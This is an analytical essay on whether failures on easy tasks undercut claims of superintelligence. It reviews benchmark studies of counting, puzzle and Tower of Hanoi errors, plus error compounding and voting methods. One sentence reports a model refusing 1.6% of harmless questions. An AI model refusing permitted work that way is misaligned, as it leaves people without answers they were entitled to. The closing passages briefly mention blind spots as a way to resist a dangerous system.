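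In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), Keith Adams, who was involved in starting Facebook's AI research lab, argues from a computer science perspective that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence, calculate its limits or test a system for it. He thinks abbreviations like AGI and ASI only make the word sound more technical. He prefers computational hardness, which concerns how many steps any possible program needs to solve a problem. For example, nobody knows an efficient way to find the shortest route through a long list of cities, and experts strongly doubt that one exists. Such limits apply to every computer, however clever its program. Adams thinks people who want drastic measures, such as a ban on AI research, should have to base their case on something equally rigorous.

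Adams is wrong that no formal concept of intelligence exists, because Legg and Hutter defined one and others have proved theorems about it. He could fairly reply that, according to those theorems, the results depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. The bigger problem with his argument is that computational hardness doesn't measure how capable a machine is compared with people. Neither people nor chimpanzees can efficiently find the shortest route through a thousand cities, yet people have power over chimpanzees. A machine could outdo people at everything by finding better approximate answers, without solving any problem that computer scientists consider hard. Delivery companies already do well with approximate routes. Governments also act on many ideas that have no mathematical definition, including negligence and public health.

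Alexander's essay defends such words on the general ground that concepts are "bundles of useful correlations". "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for many separate claims, about lifting, boxing, grip and so on, which are almost certain to be true together. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no objective answer, since one could win at boxing and the other at lifting. "Strength" is still a useful word, because arm strength is related to grip strength and to winning fights. Alexander reports a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands, and one of 0.72 between their verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. By that standard, intelligence is about as useful a concept as strength.

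His defence also explains when the word misleads. Like the common factor in test scores, these correlations hold only within the group that researchers tested. A person who plays excellent chess can almost certainly also read a map and hold a conversation, but the chess program Stockfish can do neither, because its chess ability doesn't come from what makes human abilities correlate.

### How far the generality of current models helps

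Today's models are much less vulnerable to this objection than Stockfish. Most of Microsoft's 2025 results used o3, a general-purpose model that also writes programs and essays, and o3 scored 78.6% without the simulated panel of doctors. In a study by Krithik Viswanath and colleagues, general models also beat AI tools made for doctors in all three evaluations, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026). Kelly argued in 2017 that a mind for everything could never match specialised ones at their own jobs. The result is the opposite of what he led readers to expect, though it doesn't completely refute him, because a specialised tool built on the best general model might do better still.

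A high score from such a model is therefore evidence about its other abilities. If one language model beats another at mathematics, it will probably also be better at programming and law, so it is usually fair to call it more intelligent. It is much less safe to say that a model is more intelligent than people, even when it has just beaten experts at something, because it can far outperform people in one field and do worse than them in another. A high score is also weaker evidence about skills that developers don't train for. Patel observes that developers are making models smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as programming, which has little to do with gaining power.

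Bostrom's definition passes the test. It already requires superiority in virtually all domains, so substituting it for "superintelligence" doesn't change the argument. Anything that met the definition would almost certainly plan better than people, because planning is too important to be one of the few exceptions. But it is hard to show that a particular system meets it, and a result on one task, such as chess, diagnosis or proving theorems, is not enough. Even a system that did meet it would not automatically have money, legal authority or control of any machinery, so anyone predicting that it would take power needs to explain how it would get them.

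## Failures on simple reasoning tasks: what the experiments found

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right every time, on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question, they averaged 86%. Errors in reading images caused 73% of all the models' wrong answers.

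One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. There are four. Another is to list the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

### Choosing the questions

Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, used AI mistakes that people had shared on social media to draw up a list of skills to test, such as counting objects, reading a chart or following a formatting rule. They then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four tries. The mistake also had to be easy to explain and absurd for a model that does expert work. For each question they wrote close variants, with different names, order or pictures, and kept only those that at least one model also got wrong.

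Four people then tried each original question using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. If fewer than three of them got it right, Kelly and colleagues dropped the question and its variants. They dropped many more after checking for ambiguous wording and wrong answers. This left 136 families, each with one original question and three variants.

At least one model had already failed each question, so the results don't show how often models make mistakes in everyday use. Like the attacks on the Go program KataGo, the exam was designed to find weaknesses. But 16 of the 18 tested models were released after the questions were written, so the writers couldn't have targeted those models' particular weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues did use the tested models' answers in the final selection, both to look for faulty questions and to choose one variant to drop from each family. If no variant was faulty,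 they dropped one that models usually got right, which made the exam slightly harder.

People made mistakes too. On the final set of original questions, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. Their score would have been lower without the rule that three of the four people had to answer each question correctly. On one candidate question, three of the four left out or added a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence. "Easy" therefore means that most people get the answer right, usually in a minute or two. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly, so nobody knows whether a person would beat the models' 86%.

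### Scoring consistency

Each model answered each question six times. The usual score is the share of right answers. The consistency score for a question is the chance that four answers, picked at random from the six, are all right. There are 15 ways to pick four answers from six, and a single wrong answer is left out of only 5 of them, so one wrong answer lowers the score to 1/3. Two wrong answers lower it to 1/15, and three or more lower it to zero. Multiplying the scores of the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 picked answers, four per question, are right.

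Suppose a model is asked each of the four questions in a family six times and gets one answer wrong. It has answered 23 of 24 correctly, or 96%, but its score for the family is only 33%.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right every time, whole family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
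| GPT-5.6 Sol (previous generation) | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (a small, fast model) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Even a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 out of 16 only 61% of the time if its mistakes fell at random. The five best models do much better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost consistency comes from questions that a model gets wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it sometimes gets right. Different companies' models also tend to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, and models rarely failed on the other three questions.

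### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Researchers had used variants to expose unreliable reasoning before. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) gave models a one-line puzzle: if Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because he has Alice's six sisters plus Alice herself. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is always M + 1, regardless of the number of brothers.

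Most of the models first tested answered correctly less than 20% of the time, and several never did. The best, GPT-4o, averaged 65% correct, and Claude 3 Opus averaged 43%. The usual wrong answer was M, the number of sisters Alice has, which leaves out Alice herself.

Changing the numbers greatly affected accuracy, although it doesn't change the reasoning required. When Alice had one sister and four brothers, GPT-4 was right nearly every time in 60 tries. When she had four sisters and one brother, it was wrong nearly every time. Taking the most common of several answers wouldn't have helped, because on the hard versions the most common answer was wrong. Adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised the average scores, even though the puzzle already referred to her as "she".

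Nezhurina and colleagues then changed only the final question, to find out which step was failing. Models could say how many siblings Alice had, how many brothers her sister had, and how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer as the original puzzle, M + 1. So the models could read the sentence, add the numbers and recognize that Alice is a girl, but they often failed to combine these steps to work out how many sisters her brother had.

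OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better. On a harder version about cousins, it was right nearly every time, while GPT-4o was right less than 20% of the time. Nezhurina et al. then wrote a puzzle about two circles of colleagues with one woman in common. o1-preview's accuracy on this puzzle ranged from under 60% to over 80%, depending on a single number in it. Later models may have trained on the published puzzle, so their success on the original wording is weak evidence of better reasoning.

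### New numbers and irrelevant details

The Alice experiments used a handful of puzzles. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach in *GSM-Symbolic*, using 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They turned each question into a template, generated 50 versions with different names and numbers, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions.

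The researchers also made the questions longer. In one, a hotel phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes, $0.50 a minute until minute 25 and $0.30 a minute after that, with 25% off any bill over $10. An hour's call costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24, or $18 after the discount. The basic version leaves out the third rate and the discount.

Finally, they added details that don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, since small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

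| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more steps | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that models match questions to similar ones in their training data instead of reasoning formally. The results in the column for new names and numbers support this least. Small models lost several points, but GPT-4o lost almost nothing and o1-mini gained. Desi Ivanova and others argued that the researchers had used the wrong statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drop is not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

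The irrelevant details had a much larger effect, even on the best models. The effect persisted when the researchers first showed a model eight worked examples of the same question without the extra detail. However, some of the added details make the questions confusing. One question is about how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer ignores the donation, but a careful reader might wonder why the question mentions it.

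The newer models tested in *Humanity's First Exam* are far more reliable at this kind of task. On its mathematical and rule-following questions, the 18 models averaged 98% on a single try with the original wording, and GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly every time on 98.3% of question families.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, several of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, made a more ambitious claim in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could increase step by step, and reported that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. They suggested that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

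The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player first moves the top n − 1 out of the way, then moves the largest, then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens.

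Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that some of the tests were impossible to pass. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes about 10 tokens, so the full answer for 13 disks exceeds the models' output limit. In another puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, but the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving it.

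Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. Writing out the 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens. A person making one move a second would need nine hours, and would probably make a mistake too.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, removing the Tower of Hanoi results above 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They also pointed out that the models had started failing at seven or eight disks, when the full solution still fit within their output limit. Lawsen accepts this. He thinks the models may have cut their answers short because they expected the full list of moves to be too long, and some did write that they were stopping for this reason. But with eight disks, the first wrong move typically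 came around move 40 of 255, so the models were making mistakes and not just stopping early. The models also mostly failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

A small error rate per move could explain much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. The last column below assumes a model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistakes |
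|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically zero |

The model's skill is the same in every row, but its chance of a perfect answer falls sharply because the number of moves doubles with each disk. Slips would also explain why giving the models the solution method didn't help, since knowing a method doesn't prevent slips in carrying it out. But slips don't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, after getting through more than 100 moves with 10. They also don't explain the failures on the short river crossing, which Shojaee and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of similar puzzles on the web.

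Shojaee and colleagues object to letting models write programs, because the standard solution is probably in their training data. They compare it to letting a student use software in an integration exam. This is a fair reason to test reasoning without tools, but it doesn't justify ignoring what a model can do with them. The revised experiments show that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at long procedures and at one short planning puzzle. They don't show a fundamental barrier, because experiments on a few models can't establish what later models will be unable to do.

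### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficient learning, designed the ARC puzzles to be unlike anything a model has practiced. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Models that answer without reasoning in written steps still do poorly even on ARC-AGI-1. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3, made rapid progress, and by March 2026 ARC-AGI-2 was "almost saturated", according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

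ARC-AGI-3, which replaced it that month, consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions they need. To set a human baseline, the ARC Prize organization tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Excluding those who gave up makes the baseline harder to beat.

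The first results looked like strong evidence of a gap. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In 160 recorded games, the models often identified the effect of a single action correctly but misinterpreted how the whole game worked. Sometimes they dropped a correct hypothesis or kept a wrong one.

The gap closed within the year. In July 2026, an AI agent named Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho can have a program written to model a game, test it against what has happened so far and use it to plan. A score on public games is weaker evidence than one on hidden games, since developers can study the public ones. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model then scored up to 99.9% on games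 that are not public. At its maximum reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

The result depends heavily on how the model keeps track of the game. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. With OpenAI's system, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. ARC Prize now reports both figures. The standard set-up is better for comparing different companies' models, while OpenAI's system is closer to how people play, because people keep their memories from one move to the next.

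ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, so they leave out much of the real world's complexity.

### What causes the errors

Perception is now the largest problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, mistakes about an object's position, its direction or the path of a line make up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting makes up another 23%. Most miscounts are off by one. Models repeatedly struggle with objects that partly hide one another, such as keys bunched on a ring. An AI model sorted the errors into these categories, so the shares are approximate, but a second model from another company assigned the same cause 84% of the time.

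Longer reasoning does little for these errors, as the scores of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon show:

| Type of question | Right every time, low reasoning effort | Right every time, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Reasoning and language | 63.1% | 83.7% |
| Position and space | 67.9% | 73.1% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

A model that misreads a picture can get the wrong answer even if its reasoning is perfect. Unlike models, people did best on vision in the tests of candidate questions and worst on mathematics and rule-following, where they were right 76% of the time.

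Tokenisation causes a different kind of error. A language model receives a word as one or more tokens rather than as letters, so counting the letters in "strawberry" or reversing a word is harder for it than for a child who can spell. A model can get around this by writing the word out one letter at a time, which is probably part of why more reasoning raised consistency by 26 points on questions about reordering and editing text. Tokenisation can't explain the Alice failures, because the same models answered correctly when nearly identical sentences were followed by a different question.

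Familiar wording misleads models when a question differs from a well-known one in an important detail. This accounts for 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, where models gave the textbook answer to an altered riddle or accepted a false premise. Subtracting the kiwis is probably a similar mistake, since school problems usually contain only the numbers a student needs. People do this too, and when Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

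Mistakes in carrying out simple procedures probably caused much of the Tower of Hanoi collapse. Small models now make most of these mistakes, accounting for 111 of the 132 cases that Kelly and colleagues found. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right answer step by step and then wrote down a different one.

Some failures had nothing to do with reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5 ran out of space before finishing 2% of its answers. This affected 15% of the families of related questions, because one unfinished answer can invalidate a whole family. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of harmless questions, which lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

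Of the 251 question families that had passed the test with people, Kelly and colleagues threw out 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys, unreliable grading or variants that changed the task. Afterwards, an AI check found that about 3% of the remaining answers marked wrong might be right. The share could be higher for the best models, because they get nearly all the sound questions right. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors come almost entirely from about 11 of the 544 questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time. Either a persistent blind spot or wrong answer keys would produce this pattern.

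## What failures on simple tasks show about superintelligence

An AI model that proves theorems but miscounts coffee mugs seems to lack something basic. Sceptics can turn that impression into an argument:

1. A general intelligence would not fail at tasks that almost anyone finds easy.
2. This system does fail at such tasks.
3. Therefore it is not generally intelligent.
4. A superintelligence must be generally intelligent.
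5. Therefore the system is not a superintelligence.

The reasoning is valid. Step 2 is true of every model that Kelly and colleagues tested, because each got some easy questions wrong. Step 4 is true under Bostrom's definition, since a system must be general to outdo people in virtually all domains. Whether the argument is sound therefore depends on whether step 1 is true.

### Odd mistakes and unfamiliar minds

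Step 1 would also rule out people, because individual people got about one in eleven of the final questions in *Humanity's First Exam* wrong. Nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. People can be biased, excusing human errors as slips while treating a model's errors as evidence about its intelligence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses this bias using the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds against an inflated idea of what people can do.

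People and models also find different things hard. Across 19 types of question, models tended to do best on the types that people got wrong most often (a correlation of −0.64). People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. A machine could write a similar exam for people, using tasks that are trivial for the machine, such as calculating a hundred digits of pi without pen and paper.

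Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that we should expect odd errors from a mind designed differently from ours. Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that labelled the original correctly gets the new version badly wrong. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and others showed that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. The programs use a different method from people, so they fail on different pictures.

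Optical illusions are the human equivalent of these failures. Arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines can make the lines look unequal, and a creature immune to the illusion might find our mistake ridiculous. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that nobody treats illusions as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

The parallel is good but incomplete, because a person who knows about the illusion can measure the lines and give the right answer, even though they still look unequal. An odd error is therefore weaker evidence against superintelligence when the system can discover the error and work around it than when it keeps repeating it.

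Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn enthusiasts against the opposite mistake, inferring from a model's high score on an IQ test that it has the other abilities we would expect of a person with that score. Both warnings are about results on one task or a few. Failing easy tasks of many unrelated kinds would be good evidence against a system's general ability.

### Ability and performance

A system may also fail because of how the task is posed. Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that fair comparisons between people and machines need this distinction. Babies, for example, stare longer at an unsupported object that floats than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect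 things to fall, and that they drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity.

One of Firestone's machine examples is an image program that labelled a pattern of black, white and grey bars "crossword puzzle". The program had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and "meaningless pattern" wasn't on it. When researchers made people choose from the same kind of list, the people agreed with the program more often than they would have by chance.

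Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe similar obstacles for language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. A model may do badly when a tester asks which of two sentences is more grammatical, even though it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. A model may also need more computation to answer correctly. One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was "too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few internal steps and the right answer, "glow sticks", after more steps.

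This defence needs a limit, because otherwise any failure could be blamed on the test. Firestone gives a case where the test is hard to blame. Researchers trained several image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. The pictures were clear and simple, and there were only two possible answers. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Firestone concludes that the difference is probably deep, at least for networks of that type.

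Hidden competence is also a weaker defence against a model's failures when the claim is that it is superintelligent, rather than just intelligent, because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is about "cognitive performance". A model that could diagnose any illness under ideal conditions, but often failed in a real hospital, would not outperform doctors. Its hidden competence would still matter for safety, since a better prompt or more computing time might bring it out.

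### How small error rates add up

The sceptic's best reply is to give up step 1 and rely on the definitions. Bostrom requires a system to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, and Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform groups of experts "reliably". Under both definitions, a failure counts whatever its cause. A system that often makes simple accounting errors doesn't greatly exceed accountants, however much it knows. Most valuable work also takes many steps, so even rare errors can ruin most long jobs.

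Suppose a system has a 97% chance of getting each step of a task right, regardless of how it did on earlier steps, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail. Its chance of completing a five-step task is 0.97<sup>5</sup>, or about 86%, but for a hundred-step task it falls to 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps it can finish half the time |
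|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 86% | 5% | Practically zero | 23 |
| 99% | 95% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A system with accuracy p per step can finish ln s / ln p steps with probability s. Raising accuracy from 97% to 99.9% would look like a small gain on a benchmark, but it allows jobs thirty times as long. The formula therefore suggests that modest improvements could make a 97% system, which is nearly useless for long jobs, very useful.

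It is uncertain whether real errors behave like this. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that results on a set of research and programming tasks fit fairly well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person. If that pattern holds, a system that succeeds half the time on hour-long tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 50 seconds or less.

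Ord has since changed his mind and concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) quotes this conclusion in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, but shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish it either. Suppose a system never makes a mistake on half of its jobs and gets each step right 94% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 97%, as before, but it finishes about 50% of hundred-step jobs instead of 5%. The failure rate per step seems to fall as jobs get longer only because the system fails the hard jobs early.

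Assuming that errors are independent can also make the estimate too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number beside each and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. The models had all the information and the method they needed, and most were nearly perfect on the first step. Even so, the best model tested without written reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes later, though reasoning models did not.

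Lengthening a task can make its individual steps harder. In four experiments with two open-weight reasoning models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested, and the models did worse on the opening steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to consult.

### Checking, retrying and voting

The table above assumes that nobody notices a mistake, but people often catch theirs. In the data Ord used, people succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. If their failure rate were constant, they would have succeeded about 6% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, although mixing stronger and weaker people in one group could produce the same pattern.

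An AI system can check its work too. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and makes the system try again whenever it finds an error. On each attempt, the system is right with probability 0.97 and makes an error that the checker misses with probability 0.003. The step is therefore eventually right 0.97 / 0.973 = 99.7% of the time, and the chance of getting a hundred steps right rises from 5% to 73%.

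If no checker is available, the system can vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, ask a model the same question repeatedly until one answer leads every other by k votes. If the model chooses the right answer with probability p and a single wrong answer otherwise, the right one wins with probability

p<sup>k</sup> / (p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>)

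| Method, at 97% accuracy per try | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One try | 5% |
| Checker that catches 90% of errors | 73% |
| Checker that catches 99% of errors | 97% |
| Voting with a lead of 2 | 91% |
| Voting with a lead of 3 | 99.7% |

With a lead of five, the same system would have a 97% chance of finishing a million steps. Meyerson and colleagues applied the method to the Tower of Hanoi, a disk puzzle that reasoning models had solved reliably only with up to five or six disks. They asked the models for one move at a time, chose each move by vote, and threw out answers with signs of confusion, such as a wrong format. The system completed more than a million moves without an error, using fairly small models that didn't reason in written steps first.

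This is strong evidence that the earlier collapse didn't reveal a limit on what people can build from such models. But somebody had already divided the puzzle into steps. Nobody can give a system the task of writing a peace treaty as a list of a million small questions with exact answers, and deciding what the steps are may be the hardest part of the work.

Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one. If a model chooses the right answer only 20% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time, voting until one answer leads by three cuts its chance of being right to under 2%. Voting therefore can't help with the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* that a model gets wrong on every try. Asking another company's model may not help much either, since different models tend to fail on the same questions. A separate tool, such as a program that measures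 the picture, would be more useful.

### Three explanations of a failure

A system may fail an easy task because it lacks the ability, because it has the ability but uses it unreliably, or because the test measures something else. Researchers would expect different results from a retest depending on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | Asking the same question again | Asking close variants | Changing the format or allowing more time |
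|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks the ability | Wrong nearly every time | Mostly wrong | Still wrong |
| It is unreliable | Sometimes right | Sometimes right, with no clear pattern | May help, but some errors remain |
| The test measures something else | Often wrong in the same way | Wrong while the obstacle remains | Right once the obstacle is gone |

The networks that couldn't tell whether two shapes were the same probably lacked the ability, since even a million examples didn't help. The models that lost track of a running total could do each step, so they were unreliable rather than incapable. The "crossword puzzle" label mostly reflected which answers were permitted.

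Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to answer their questions. One of their reasons is weak, because they count a model as able to solve a family of four related questions if it gets at least one answer right in 16 tries, which a lucky guess could achieve. Their better evidence is that failing one question hardly predicts failing the others. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answer had errors on only one question. The model got the other three right on all six tries, which it would not do if it couldn't count.

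But a model that miscounts the same picture six times out of six isn't making random slips either. It can count, but it may lack a narrower ability, such as separating keys that overlap. So the first two explanations can both be true, depending on how narrowly one defines an ability. Researchers could test whether overlap causes the errors by making many pictures that differ only in how much the keys overlap and seeing where the errors begin. Millière and Rathkopf think looking inside the model is the most direct way to find out whether something is interfering with an ability it has.

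### Superintelligence with a blind spot

Consider a hypothetical system that outperforms every expert at science, law and strategy but always miscounts overlapping objects in pictures, however much it is trained. Read literally, Good's definition excludes this system, because it requires superiority in every intellectual activity, including counting objects.

Bostrom's "virtually all" permits some exceptions, so whether the system qualifies depends on how many fields its weakness affects. Overlapping objects appear in X-rays, warehouses and satellite photographs. If the system couldn't work around its weakness, it might do worse than people in every field that uses such pictures, which would add up to many exceptions. If it could use a separate counting program, there might be no exceptions.

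Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard than Good in most respects, since their system must beat tens of thousands of experts. But they tolerate blind spots more. They expect real systems to have uneven abilities, and they judge the results of whole projects. A miscount wouldn't matter if another part of the system corrected it before the project ended. But under Chollet's definition, the system's failure to learn after so many corrections would itself be a reason to rate its intelligence lower.

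A system could be as consequential as a superintelligence without meeting any of these definitions. For example, the system that finishes only 5% of its hundred-step jobs has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once if it makes a hundred independent attempts at a job. That is enough for an attacker looking for a way into a computer network, who needs only one success and whose failures may do them little harm, or for a mathematician who can check each proof by computer. The system would be no use to a surgeon, who has one attempt per patient.

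A lasting blind spot would also give people a way to resist a dangerous system, if they found it in time and it affected something the system needed to do. Researchers exploited a blind spot in the Go program KataGo to beat it with a trick that a novice might see through.
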